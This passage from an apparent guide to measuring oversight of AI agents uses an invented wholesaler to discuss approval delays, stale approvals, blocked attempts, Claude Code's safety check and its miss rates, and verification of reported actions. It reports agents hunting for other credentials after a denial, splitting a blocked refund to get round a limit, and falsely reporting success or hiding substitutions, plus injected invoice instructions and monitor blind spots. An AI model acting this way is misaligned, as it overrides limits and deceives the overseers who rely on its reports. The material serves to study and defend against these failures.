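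Survival analysis avoids this by using the time each undecided request is known to have waited. Statisticians call such a request censored, meaning that observation ended before the event occurred. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) applies to patients. For approval requests, the share still undecided after time *t* is:

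*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every decision time up to *t*

Here *d* is the number of decisions at that time and *n* is the number of requests still waiting just before it. The ten requests give:

| Hours since creation | Still waiting (*n*) | Decided (*d*) | Share still undecided |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 53% |
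| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40% |

Between the second and third rows, *n* falls by three because one request was decided and the two still open at the end of the month drop out. The share undecided first drops below half at 10 hours, so the estimated median is 10 hours instead of 4. The share undecided stays at 40% until the limit, and nobody can tell from the data how long the expired requests would have taken.

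The method assumes that reviewers would have decided the requests that left the count early about as quickly as those that stayed. That is plausible for requests still undecided when the month ended, but less so if the agent withdraws requests that reviewers have been avoiding.

*Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) uses this method for pull requests, treating those still open as censored. Pull requests with a requested reviewer took longer to reach a decision, probably because they needed more specialised checking. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) does the same for another project, and its forum data show how large the bias can be. Of 6,235 discussions, 3,279 had an accepted answer, and the median time to that answer was 1.13 days. Half of all discussions is about 3,118, or 95%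 of the answered ones, so the median across all discussions would be about as long as the 95th percentile among those answered.

### Approved on Monday, executed on Thursday

An approval can also become out of date. Suppose a reviewer at the wholesaler approves a $12,400 invoice on Monday for payment on Thursday. On Wednesday, a colleague changes the supplier's bank details. If the payment instruction identifies only the supplier, the software will look up the bank details on Thursday and pay into an account the reviewer never saw. If the change was fraudulent, the wholesaler may be unable to recover the money.

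Saving the approved values solves only part of the problem. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software stores the whole action when it asks for approval and later resumes from that copy, so the values can't change in between. The wholesaler would then pay the account that was on file on Monday. That would keep a fraudulent change of account from diverting the payment, but if the change was genuine, the money would go to an account the supplier may have closed.

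A time limit on approvals reduces the risk. If approvals lasted 24 hours, Monday's approval would lapse before Thursday and a reviewer would have to review the request again. The company should record this as a lapsed approval, separate from an expired request, because a person made a decision. But the limit would force reviewers to repeat many sound approvals, and it wouldn't catch a change made an hour after the decision.

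In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) tested how well a decision's age predicts whether it is still valid. They judged actions from five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, and judged each one again eight simulation steps later. Depending on the system, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, in either direction. In two systems the share was already near 48% after one step and barely rose afterwards, so a shorter time limit would have helped little. Supplier records change far less often than these simulations, but they too can change at any moment.

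The software should therefore recheck the action just before execution. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe a $4,800 insurance payout approved under a rule that requires senior review for payouts of $5,000 or more. Before payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their system stores the facts behind each approval, cancels the permission to proceed if one of them changes, and checks again before paying. Unrelated changes leave the approval valid, which avoids needless repeat requests. Changing a fact back doesn't restore the old approval, which is a sensible precaution in case someone briefly altered a bank account.

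In a scripted test of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the test shows that the mechanism works as intended but not how often approvals become invalid in practice.

The recheck's scope matters as much as its timing. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval triggers a new evaluation of the rules instead of directly authorising the action. That would stop the Thursday payment only if a rule checked whether the account had changed since the reviewer saw it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends also checking that the approver still has the authority to approve and that nobody has already used the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,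 2026) likewise limits each approval to one execution, so a repeated instruction can't pay the same invoice twice.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that a record can still change in the short time between the recheck and the action. To prevent this, the software has to compare the records and act in a single step that no other change can interrupt. If an outside bank makes this impossible, the wholesaler could lock the supplier's record until it has sent the payment.

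If the recheck finds new bank details, the software should hold the payment and show the reviewer both account numbers. The wholesaler launched all 1,643 of its approved actions, but it can still calculate a stale approval rate, the share of approved actions that went ahead after a relevant change. To do this, it would compare the relevant records at each decision and launch. If 5 actions went ahead after such a change, the rate would be 0.3%, and someone should check those 5 first.

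## What do blocked attempts reveal?

A blocked attempt shows that a control stopped an action, but not that the action would have done harm. In the wholesaler's invented month, rules and automatic checks blocked 120 of the 10,000 proposals, from 45 tasks. Suppose an accountant inspects all 120 and finds that 18 were out of bounds, meaning they went beyond what company policy or the task allowed. The precision of the blocks, the share that stopped something out of bounds, is then 18 of 120, or 15%. The other 102 were payments, refunds and corrections that both company policy and the task allowed.

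The 102 needless blocks among nearly 10,000 sound proposals amount to a false alarm rate of only about 1%. Precision is still just 15% because out-of-bounds proposals are so rare that even a few false alarms per thousand can outnumber them.

The precision also differs widely between kinds of block. Suppose the accountant sorts the 120 as follows:

| Kind of block | Attempts | Tasks | Out of bounds | What the accountant mostly found |
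|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Missing permission | 46 | 9 | 0 | The agent's account had lost access to one region's customer records |
| Limit exceeded | 38 | 17 | 5 | The agent had filed refunds for damaged goods as late deliveries, which have a $100 cap |
| Forbidden action | 14 | 7 | 9 | Invoices asked for payment to accounts that weren't on file |
| Judgement by an automatic check | 22 | 12 | 4 | Orders were unusual but legitimate |

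Restoring the lost access would cut the total to 74 and raise precision to 24%, with no change in how the agent behaves.

### What each kind of block suggests

A missing permission usually means that the company set the permissions badly. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that decide which permissions an agent gets for each task. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, adds that the user may not have granted the permission yet, or the agent may be exploring its options. A block is more worrying if the agent then looks for another way in. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got an authentication error and began searching for other credentials without asking. That agent was exceeding its instructions, even if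 its permissions were also set badly.

When an agent exceeds a limit, it has often misunderstood something. In the example, the wholesaler owed 33 of the 38 refunds, but the agent had given the wrong reason for them. The other five attempts were all for the same $180 refund for a late delivery. A limit can also be out of date. If suppliers raise their prices and many payments land just above an old limit, the company should change the limit.

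Attempts at a forbidden action deserve a closer look because the rule leaves less room for interpretation. Nine of the wholesaler's 14 attempts were out of bounds, a precision of 64%. The agent may have exceeded its instructions, or it may have followed instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, such as an invoice with instructions to pay a new account. The log should therefore list the documents the agent had read before the attempt.

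The prohibition itself can be faulty, however. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into rules for agents. From one retailer's policy, the software drafted a rule that would have blocked the customer lookup tools until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the agent needed those tools to authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have gone any further. The software found the contradiction and removed the tools from the rule.

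A prohibition with no blocked attempts may have nothing enforcing it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written into Claude Code's instruction files and found that only 4.4% had a matching built-in control. If an agent breaks one of the others, no fixed rule will stop it. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automatic check to read the instruction file, so that check might still stop the agent.

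Judgements by an automatic check are the hardest to interpret, because any of these causes can produce them. In a case from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the check blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. We can't tell from the attempt alone whether Claude misunderstood the role or knowingly went too far. *Environment Steering* (2026) attributes a violation either to a mistake the agent is unaware of or to an attack that has diverted it, but leaves out faults in the company's own settings, which caused at least 46 of the wholesaler's 120 blocks.

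Some blocks involve no judgement. Claude Code, for example, blocks an action as a precaution if its check returns no usable answer. An outage could therefore look like a sudden rise in dangerous behaviour unless the company counts these cases separately.

### How Claude Code's automatic check works

The check in Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published its design and error rates. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action can pass through three steps:

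1. Fixed rules let harmless tools run, such as those that only read or search files. Most edits to files in the project folder also run without further review.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. This is an AI model that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model takes a slower second look at the same information and reasons about it before deciding.

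The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives through them. But without the tool results, the model can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
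|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls. It also increased misses, because it could release actions that the filter had flagged but couldn't catch those the filter had let through, so any action it released by mistake became a miss. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only 9 of 52 actions, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%.

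In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a clerk at the wholesaler who asks the agent to sort out a supplier's account hasn't told it to pay every open invoice.

These error rates also show why precision is usually low:

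precision = *b*·*h* ÷ (*b*·*h* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

Here *b* is the share of actions that are out of bounds. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate *h* was 83% and the false alarm rate *f* was 0.4%.

| Out of bounds per 10,000 actions | Correct blocks | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

With the fast filter alone, the precision in the middle row would be about 1%. The same check can have a precision of 2% at one company and 68% at another, depending on how often their agents overreach.

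### Why an independent test found far more misses

A miss rate depends heavily on which actions are in the test. In August, Anthropic reported a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7% also isn't comparable with the 17% from March, because the two tests used different actions. On the dangerous commands shown to human testers, the check's miss rate was 11%.

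Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them deliberately vague, to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and delete old files or branches of code. They then classified the agent's 253 attempts to change something.

| | All actions | Reviewed by the check | File edits that skip the check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
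| Out of bounds, blocked | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Out of bounds, allowed | 115 | 64 | 51 |
| Sound, blocked | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Sound, allowed | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| *Miss rate* | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| *False alarm rate* | 20% | 32% | 0% |

The file edits explain only part of the difference, because the check still missed 70% of the out-of-bounds actions it reviewed. The main reason is that the researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, and a job it must leave alone has almost the same name. Judging the command requires knowing which job belongs to whom, but the check doesn't receive the tool results that contain this information. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which the agent accidentally went too far, so Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't comparable.

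Their test covers only one model, in simulated systems, and the check as it worked in April 2026. A second model labeled which actions were out of bounds, and a person agreed with its labels in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Vague requests are common in offices, so the 17% may not apply to a company's own work.

Precision in this test was 55% (27 of 49 blocks), far above the wholesaler's 15%, even though the check missed most of the actions it should have stopped. Precision was high because 56% of the actions were out of bounds. A company therefore can't tell from the precision of its blocks alone how many bad actions got through.

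### One session in ten

Blocked attempts at a real company are harder to interpret because outsiders see only the count. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code's check denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the technology company Gusto since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

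False alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. If each reviewed call has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is 1 − 0.996^*n*, which reaches 10% at about 26 calls. Sessions of that length would match Gusto's figure even if no agent overreached. This assumes that false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few sessions, it takes more calls to reach 10%.

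One Gusto engineer said the check had correctly stopped him, because the agent was drifting from his request. To support the broader claim, Gusto would need to inspect a random sample of its denials and report how many were justified.

### When the count falls

Suppose the wholesaler's correct blocks fall from 18 in June to 9 in July. The agent may have tried half as many out-of-bounds actions, or it may have tried the same number and the rules and checks caught half as many.

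A change in the rules can have the same effect. In March, Claude Code's default rules blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists such pushes as allowed by default. A company that counted blocked attempts before and after this change could have seen the number fall even if its agents behaved as before.

To separate the causes, the wholesaler can keep a set of 50 proposals known to be out of bounds and run them through every new version of its rules and checks, with execution disabled. If the controls stop 45 of them in June and 44 in July, detection has held steady and the agent has probably improved. If they stop only 24 in July, detection has weakened. The wholesaler should hide some of the 50 from whoever adjusts the controls, as Apollo did with part of its attacks. Otherwise the controls may become good at stopping only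 those 50 proposals. It should also audit a sample of the actions that ran, in case the agent has started making a kind of mistake that isn't in the set.

### Trying again after a denial

The wholesaler's 120 blocked attempts averaged 2.7 per affected task. A high average shows that agents kept trying after being blocked. The average was 5.1 for attempts blocked by missing permissions and 1.8 for those blocked by the automatic check's judgement.

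*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured blocked actions by 12 coding agents that were not told about limits on their network access, file changes and administrative rights. Under the strictest limits, a third of the trials included at least one blocked action. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, while trials that hit the administrative rights limit averaged 1.4 denials of that type. As a result, network denials made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, and five tasks produced half of the total.

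Blocks were also most common where the limits conflicted with the work, occurring in 68% of trials on tasks that the limits had made impossible, compared with 14% on tasks where the standard solution still worked. The agents rarely gave up early. A company that sees a similar pattern should first check whether it has given its agents tasks that its limits prevent them from finishing.

Explaining a denial reduces repeated attempts. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when it received only a refusal. When agents also received the reason, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents completed after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. A company that adds explanations could therefore see its count of blocked calls fall by about a quarter without changing its rules.

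What the agent does after a denial is more informative than the number of tries. Suppose the wholesaler's 45 tasks divide as follows:

- In 19, the agent asked a person for help.
- In 14, it corrected the proposal or supplied what was missing, and then went ahead properly.
- In 8, it kept submitting the same proposal unchanged.
- In 4, it changed the proposal but still pursued the result that the rule forbids.

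Repeating a blocked attempt unchanged is mostly a nuisance, and the agent may have mistaken the denial for a temporary fault. The accountant should start with the last four tasks, even if they produced few blocked attempts, because the agent continued after learning that the result wasn't allowed. One of them could be the $180 refund that became two refunds of $90. Counting every later success as a recovery would group that case with the 14 proper corrections. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, which is a narrower measure than counting every later success.

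A rule can also block a retry when the agent has done nothing wrong. In an airline example from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking call failed because of a data format error. When the agent tried again, a rule blocked it because the customer's confirmation no longer counted. *NOMOS* requires fresh authorisation for every retry, since the new call may differ from what the customer approved. The wholesaler, which counts a technical retry as part of the original proposal, could limit new decisions to retries in which a value has changed.

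### Three in a row or twenty in a session

A stopping rule limits how long an agent can keep trying. In Claude Code, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the user has to decide on the next action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes.

Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be unrelated false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance for any three given actions is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. More likely, the agent has tried much the same thing three times and received the same verdict, which may have been wrong each time. In March, Anthropic described the rule as a defence against a compromised or overeager agent. Anthropic now says in its documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the company's systems. Someone has to look at the blocked actions to find out which explanation applies.

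The limit of twenty is easier to reach by accident, because the total resets only when it triggers a pause. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach twenty after about 5,000 reviewed actions even if the agent never overreached. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a rule for Codex that avoids this problem. The rule interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, so old denials stop counting.

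In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached either limit if nobody was present to answer. Anthropic now says the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A company that counted ended runs would have seen them disappear after this change.

For the wholesaler, a limit per task makes more sense than one per session. If its agent ran as a single session all month, 120 blocks would trigger a 20-block limit six times, often because blocks on unrelated invoices had added up. Stopping a task after three blocks in a row would have ended the $180 refund task before its fourth attempt. It would also have reduced that task's blocked attempts from five to three, so the wholesaler should record how many tasks were stopped as well as how many attempts were blocked.

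## Did the action do what was approved and reported?

In the wholesaler's invented month, 9,700 actions have the status "executed", which means the bank or another target system accepted the instruction. The result can still be wrong. The bank may pay twice, the ledger may still show the old balance, or the agent may tell a customer about a refund that never left the account.

Four records should agree for every action: the values the reviewer approved, the call the software sent, the resulting state of the business system, and the agent's report. A verification mismatch is a difference between any two of them. Automatic actions have no reviewer, so their first record is the values that passed the rules.

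| Records that differ | Example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and call | The reviewer lowered a payment to $3,971, but the software sent the original $4,180 | The company's software lost the change |
| Call and state | The call ordered refunds for three items, and the system credited one | The target system stopped early or misread a value |
| State and report | The agent announces a refund, but the balance hasn't changed | The agent didn't check, or relied on a misleading reply |
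| Approval and state | A supplier received an approved payment twice | Somewhere in execution; the call shows on which side |
| Call and report | The agent sent a substitute document and reports sending the original | The agent left out part of what it did |
| Approval and report | The agent reports paying $4,180 after the reviewer lowered the amount | Nobody told the agent about the change |

All four records agree if the approval matches the call, the call matches the state, and the state matches the report. If the log lacks the exact call, the company can still compare the approval with the state, but it won't know whether its own software or the bank caused a mismatch. A difference between the approval and the call can also mean that someone changed the supplier's bank details after the approval.

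### Reading the record back

The most direct check is to look at the record again after changing it:

1. Before sending the instruction, the software saves a copy of the current record.
2. It sends the instruction and waits until the target system has had time to finish.
3. It requests the record again in a separate query.
4. It compares every field with the saved copy, expecting the approved changes and no others.

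Without the saved copy, the software could confirm a new phone number but miss that the same update had erased the customer's address. *Agent World Model* (2026), which grades agents in simulated environments, also compares the database before and after each task, and has a separate verdict for partly completed tasks.

The comparison has to cover each value's type as well as its appearance. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent sent the word "False" as text instead of the logical value false. Because the software treats any non-empty text as true, the automatic reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent quoted the returned record as evidence of success.

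### Bank statements, unique keys and the raw log

Reconciliation compares the company's records with a ledger that someone else keeps. The wholesaler can match each line of its bank statement to one payment in the log by reference, amount and recipient, then investigate whatever is left over. A logged payment with no line on the statement may never have gone out, and two lines for one payment mean it was sent twice. A payment sent on the 30th may not appear until the 2nd, so the wholesaler should set a deadline for each system, such as two working days, and count a difference as a mismatch only after that.

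A payment system can prevent duplicate payments by using the proposal identifier as a unique key. It stores the result of the first payment and, if the same key arrives again, returns that result without paying again. This fails if a retry doesn't carry the original key, or if the agent submits a second proposal for the same invoice, because that proposal has a new identifier. A rule that allows only one full payment per supplier and invoice number would cover the second case.

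To check the agent's report, someone has to split it into claims and look for the tool call behind each one. "I refunded $110 to this customer" should match one refund call and one changed balance. Claims about reading are harder to check because reading doesn't change the database. If the agent says it compared 60 invoices with their contracts, only the raw log can show how many contracts it opened.

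### The wholesaler's 29 mismatches

Suppose the wholesaler makes these comparisons for all 9,700 executed actions and finds 29 mismatches, a rate of 0.3%.

| Mismatch | Number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Wrong value | 12 | The software sent the amount from before the reviewer's correction |
| Partial completion | 9 | The supplier received the money, but the invoice still shows as unpaid |
| Duplicate | 5 | The connection dropped, and the software paid again without a key |
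| Reported success with no change | 3 | The refund system accepted the request and then dropped it |

Partial completions deserve prompt attention because they can cause further errors. An invoice that still shows as unpaid invites a second payment.

The overall rate can also hide the source of the errors. If 7 of the 12 wrong values were lost corrections, they would be only 0.07% of executed actions but 7.4% of the 95 proposals that reviewers changed. The wholesaler would then know that its software often discards reviewers' corrections.

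A mean rate also gives every mismatch the same weight. Suppose 28 of the 29 mismatches are worth $20 each and the other is a $200,000 payment to the wrong account. The total is $200,560, and the mean is about $6,900, which is far from the value of any actual mismatch. If the wholesaler eliminated 14 of the small ones, its mismatch rate would fall by almost half, but their total value would fall by only 0.14%.

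The company should therefore report the number of mismatches, their total value and the value of the largest one. A mismatch's value is the amount that went wrong, which can differ from the size of the payment. If a $200,000 payment is $20 short, the mismatch is $20, but one wrong digit in the account number puts the full $200,000 at risk.

Hsu and colleagues propose pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, so that a good average can't hide a critical failure. The wholesaler could set a floor that no high-tier payment may reach the wrong account, and report any breach regardless of the overall rate. A month without a breach would be weak evidence of safety, because with 236 high-tier actions executed and no mismatches, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the mismatch rate of about 1.3%, or three such actions a month.

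### Benchmarks that inspect the result

State-based benchmarks inspect the database or files after the agent has finished, because a benchmark that graded only the agent's words could give it credit for a refund that never happened.

Liu and colleagues gave agents 420 office tasks in seven business functions, including finance and procurement. Each task ran in a fresh copy of a simulated company. They replayed a correct sequence of calls in another copy and compared the two databases, while an AI judge graded the agent's answer. Across 124 combinations of model, surrounding software and tool interface, the median pass rate was 82.6% for the database, 74.9% for the answer and 67.9% for both together. The database score somewhat overstates performance, because an agent passes that part of a read-only task by changing nothing.

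The researchers also examined the 101 tasks that one of the best combinations failed. Of its database failures, 60% involved the wrong record or value, 28% were changes the agent never made, and 11% were redundant or duplicate changes. A company that looked only for error messages would miss many of these failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes two more state-based tests. AutomationBench, which Zapier built from patterns in its customers' workflows, counts a task as completed only if every checked condition in the simulated applications holds. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the tasks, compared with 17.05% for Fable 5. On Toolathlon Verified, which has 108 tasks in office software, online shops and other applications, Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of the tasks and succeeded in all three attempts on 73.1%.

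These scores can't be converted into mismatch rates, because an agent can fail a benchmark task without a mismatch. For example, it might choose the wrong supplier and then pay that supplier exactly as it proposed, which the wholesaler would not record as a mismatch.

### How often do agents report success wrongly?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message claimed success. This share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. False claims of success occurred in 6.2% of all conversations.

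Because the two percentages differ, the wholesaler should check the agent's reports on all 10,000 proposals, not just the 9,700 executed actions. The 43 failed actions aren't among those 9,700. If the agent reported success for 36% of the failures, about 15 customers or suppliers would be waiting for money while the mismatch rate stayed at 0.3%. The agent could also report a blocked or rejected payment as complete.

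False success made up 45–48% of failures in Advani's airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may be why the share was lower, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only such setting and had just 15 cases of false success.

Some studies give agents impossible tasks to see whether they admit failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When the file-reading tool didn't work, agents failed to report the problem in anywhere from 27.5% of cases (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi-k2). Some agents invented the contents of a file they couldn't download and saved the result as if it were the original.

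Newer models still misreport their work even when nothing prevents them from finishing it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared the models' reports with the raw logs. They counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
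|---|---:|---:|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

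Anthropic's classifier found that the final report contradicted the agent's actions in about 0.20% of Claude Fable 5's training episodes, far below the 39 of 100 runs in which Smyth and colleagues found that the same model falsely claimed a complete review. The classifier covers many kinds of task and flags only clear-cut cases. The file reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study were long, and the prompts asked agents to describe how much they had covered, which gave them more opportunities to make a false claim. In training environments shared by several models, the rate fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

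Digital Applied (2026) describes another test in which newer models did much better. Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Perhaps a failed test, which leaves an error message, is easier to report than a file the agent never opened. A company should test its agent's reports on the kind of work it does, including tasks that the agent can abandon early without causing an error.

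A report can mislead without containing a false statement. In an example from *AgentDecept* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trouble attaching a file to a message, so it wrote replacement content, attached that instead and left the substitution out of its final report. At the wholesaler, the software would have to compare the attached file with the approved one to catch this, because checking that the message had an attachment would not be enough.

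### Can another AI model check the report?

Advani gave transcripts of the conversations to five AI models and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. The models tended to judge the task complete when the agent's closing message was confident. If a company had reviewed the 10% of conversations that the best model rated most suspicious, it would have found only 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word patterns would have found 72%, although half of the conversations it flagged would have been false alarms. The classifier did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so it needs examples from the company's own field.

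AI judges may do better when they see the result. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A fresh judge that saw only the final images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Robot tasks are very different from refunds, so the two studies don't settle how well a judge would do at the wholesaler. Still, a judge there should receive the customer's actual balance, and software can compare two amounts without an AI model.

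### When all four records agree on a wrong payment

Suppose a supplier invoices the wholesaler for goods that never arrived. The agent proposes the payment, the reviewer approves it, the bank pays the exact amount, and the agent reports it accurately. The comparisons show no mismatch, because they test only whether the software carried out the approved action. The planted tests in the invented month suggested that reviewers approved about 93 wrong proposals, all of which could pass these checks.

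An agent can also reach the correct final state while breaking a rule. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27–78% of a benchmark's reported successes involved procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check. If an agent must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the wholesaler has to look for that step in the log, because the balance will be the same whether or not the agent did it.

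A checker that uses the agent's own source will repeat the agent's errors. If the agent takes a recipient from an old customer list and the checker consults the same list, the two will agree. An error can also spread from one record to the next. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a user, without verifying it, that a flight booking was complete, and then added the flights to the user's calendar as confirmed. The calendar would have matched the agent's report, but only the airline's records could have shown whether the flights were booked.

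The wholesaler's bank statement is independent evidence that money left the account, but not that the right supplier received it. To check that, the wholesaler can compare its ledger with the monthly statements its suppliers send. It can also test the checker by altering 20 records in a copy of the database. If the checker finds 16 of the alterations, it detects about 80% of mismatches, so the 29 it found in the real records suggest a true total of about 36.

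## How quickly is a wrong action found and put right?

Recovery time runs from when a wrong action takes effect until the correct state is restored. It includes the time taken to detect the error, stop the agent from repeating it, and restore what the error changed. Suppose the wholesaler's software pays a supplier twice at 10:00 on Monday. An accountant spots the second payment on the bank statement at 9:00 on Tuesday and pauses the agent's payments at 9:20. The supplier returns the money at 15:00 on Thursday. Recovery took 77 hours: 23 hours to detect the error, 20 minutes to stop the agent and almost 54 hours to get the money back.

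The time taken to correct a wrong action should be counted from when the action takes effect. If it were counted from when an accountant noticed the error, a mistake that had gone unseen for a year could appear to have been fixed in an afternoon.

Most remedies shorten only one part:

| Remedy | Part it shortens |
|---|---|
| Comparing the ledger with the bank statement every hour instead of every day | Detection |
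| An alert when refunds exceed their usual number | Detection |
| A deadline for deciding whether an alert is false | Stopping |
| A stop button that any clerk may press | Stopping |
| Saved copies of each record before a change | Restoration |
| An agreed procedure with the bank for recalling payments | Restoration |

The damage from a repeated error depends on how long the agent keeps making it:

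money exposed = wrong actions per hour × average value × hours until the stop

Suppose that in another month an outdated price list leads the agent to issue three wrong refunds of $90 every hour, around the clock. If someone detects the error after 24 hours and stops the agent an hour later, 75 customers will have received a total of $6,750. Halving the detection time would cut that to $3,510. Stopping the agent as soon as the error was detected would cut it only to $6,480, and recovering the money faster wouldn't change the amount paid out.

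### Undoing, compensating and containing

Undoing an action puts the old state back. This works as long as the company controls the record and nobody has acted on the wrong version. The wholesaler can restore a customer's old address from a saved copy, but that won't bring back a parcel already sent to the wrong address.

Restoring a whole database from last night's copy can cause new errors. This erases today's correct work, which at the wholesaler would be about 450 proposals. It also erases the record of today's payments, so the agent might pay the same invoices again. Restoring only the affected records avoids this.

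Compensation is a new action that offsets the wrong one, such as a refund after a wrong charge. The standard database design for this is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. It divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating step. If an agent reserves stock, charges a customer and then fails to book a courier, the software refunds the charge and releases the stock, in that order. The customer has still been without the money for a while and may have overdrawn an account. The refund can also fail or go out twice, so it needs its own log entry and verification.

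Some wrong actions cannot be put right. Nobody can unsend an email containing another customer's bank details, and a stranger who receives a payment by mistake may have already spent it. The company can only contain the harm, by asking the recipient to delete the email or warning the customer. The log should record containment separately from recovery so that a prompt apology is not counted as recovery.

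### How reversibility should set the risk tier

Whether a wrong payment can be reversed depends on how soon someone finds the error. Suppose the wholesaler holds each payment for 30 minutes, during which it can cancel the payment at no cost. If its accountant checks for errors only the next morning, almost all of the wrong payments will already have gone out.

For each type of action, a company can therefore compare how long an undo remains possible with how long the company takes to detect 90% of the errors it finds. If detection takes longer, the action is irreversible in practice and belongs in a higher tier, with a check before it runs. If the wholesaler began checking held payments every ten minutes, it could reasonably move small payments down a tier. Large payments should stay where they are, because the check will miss some errors and one of them could be expensive.

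### The deleted database at SaaStr

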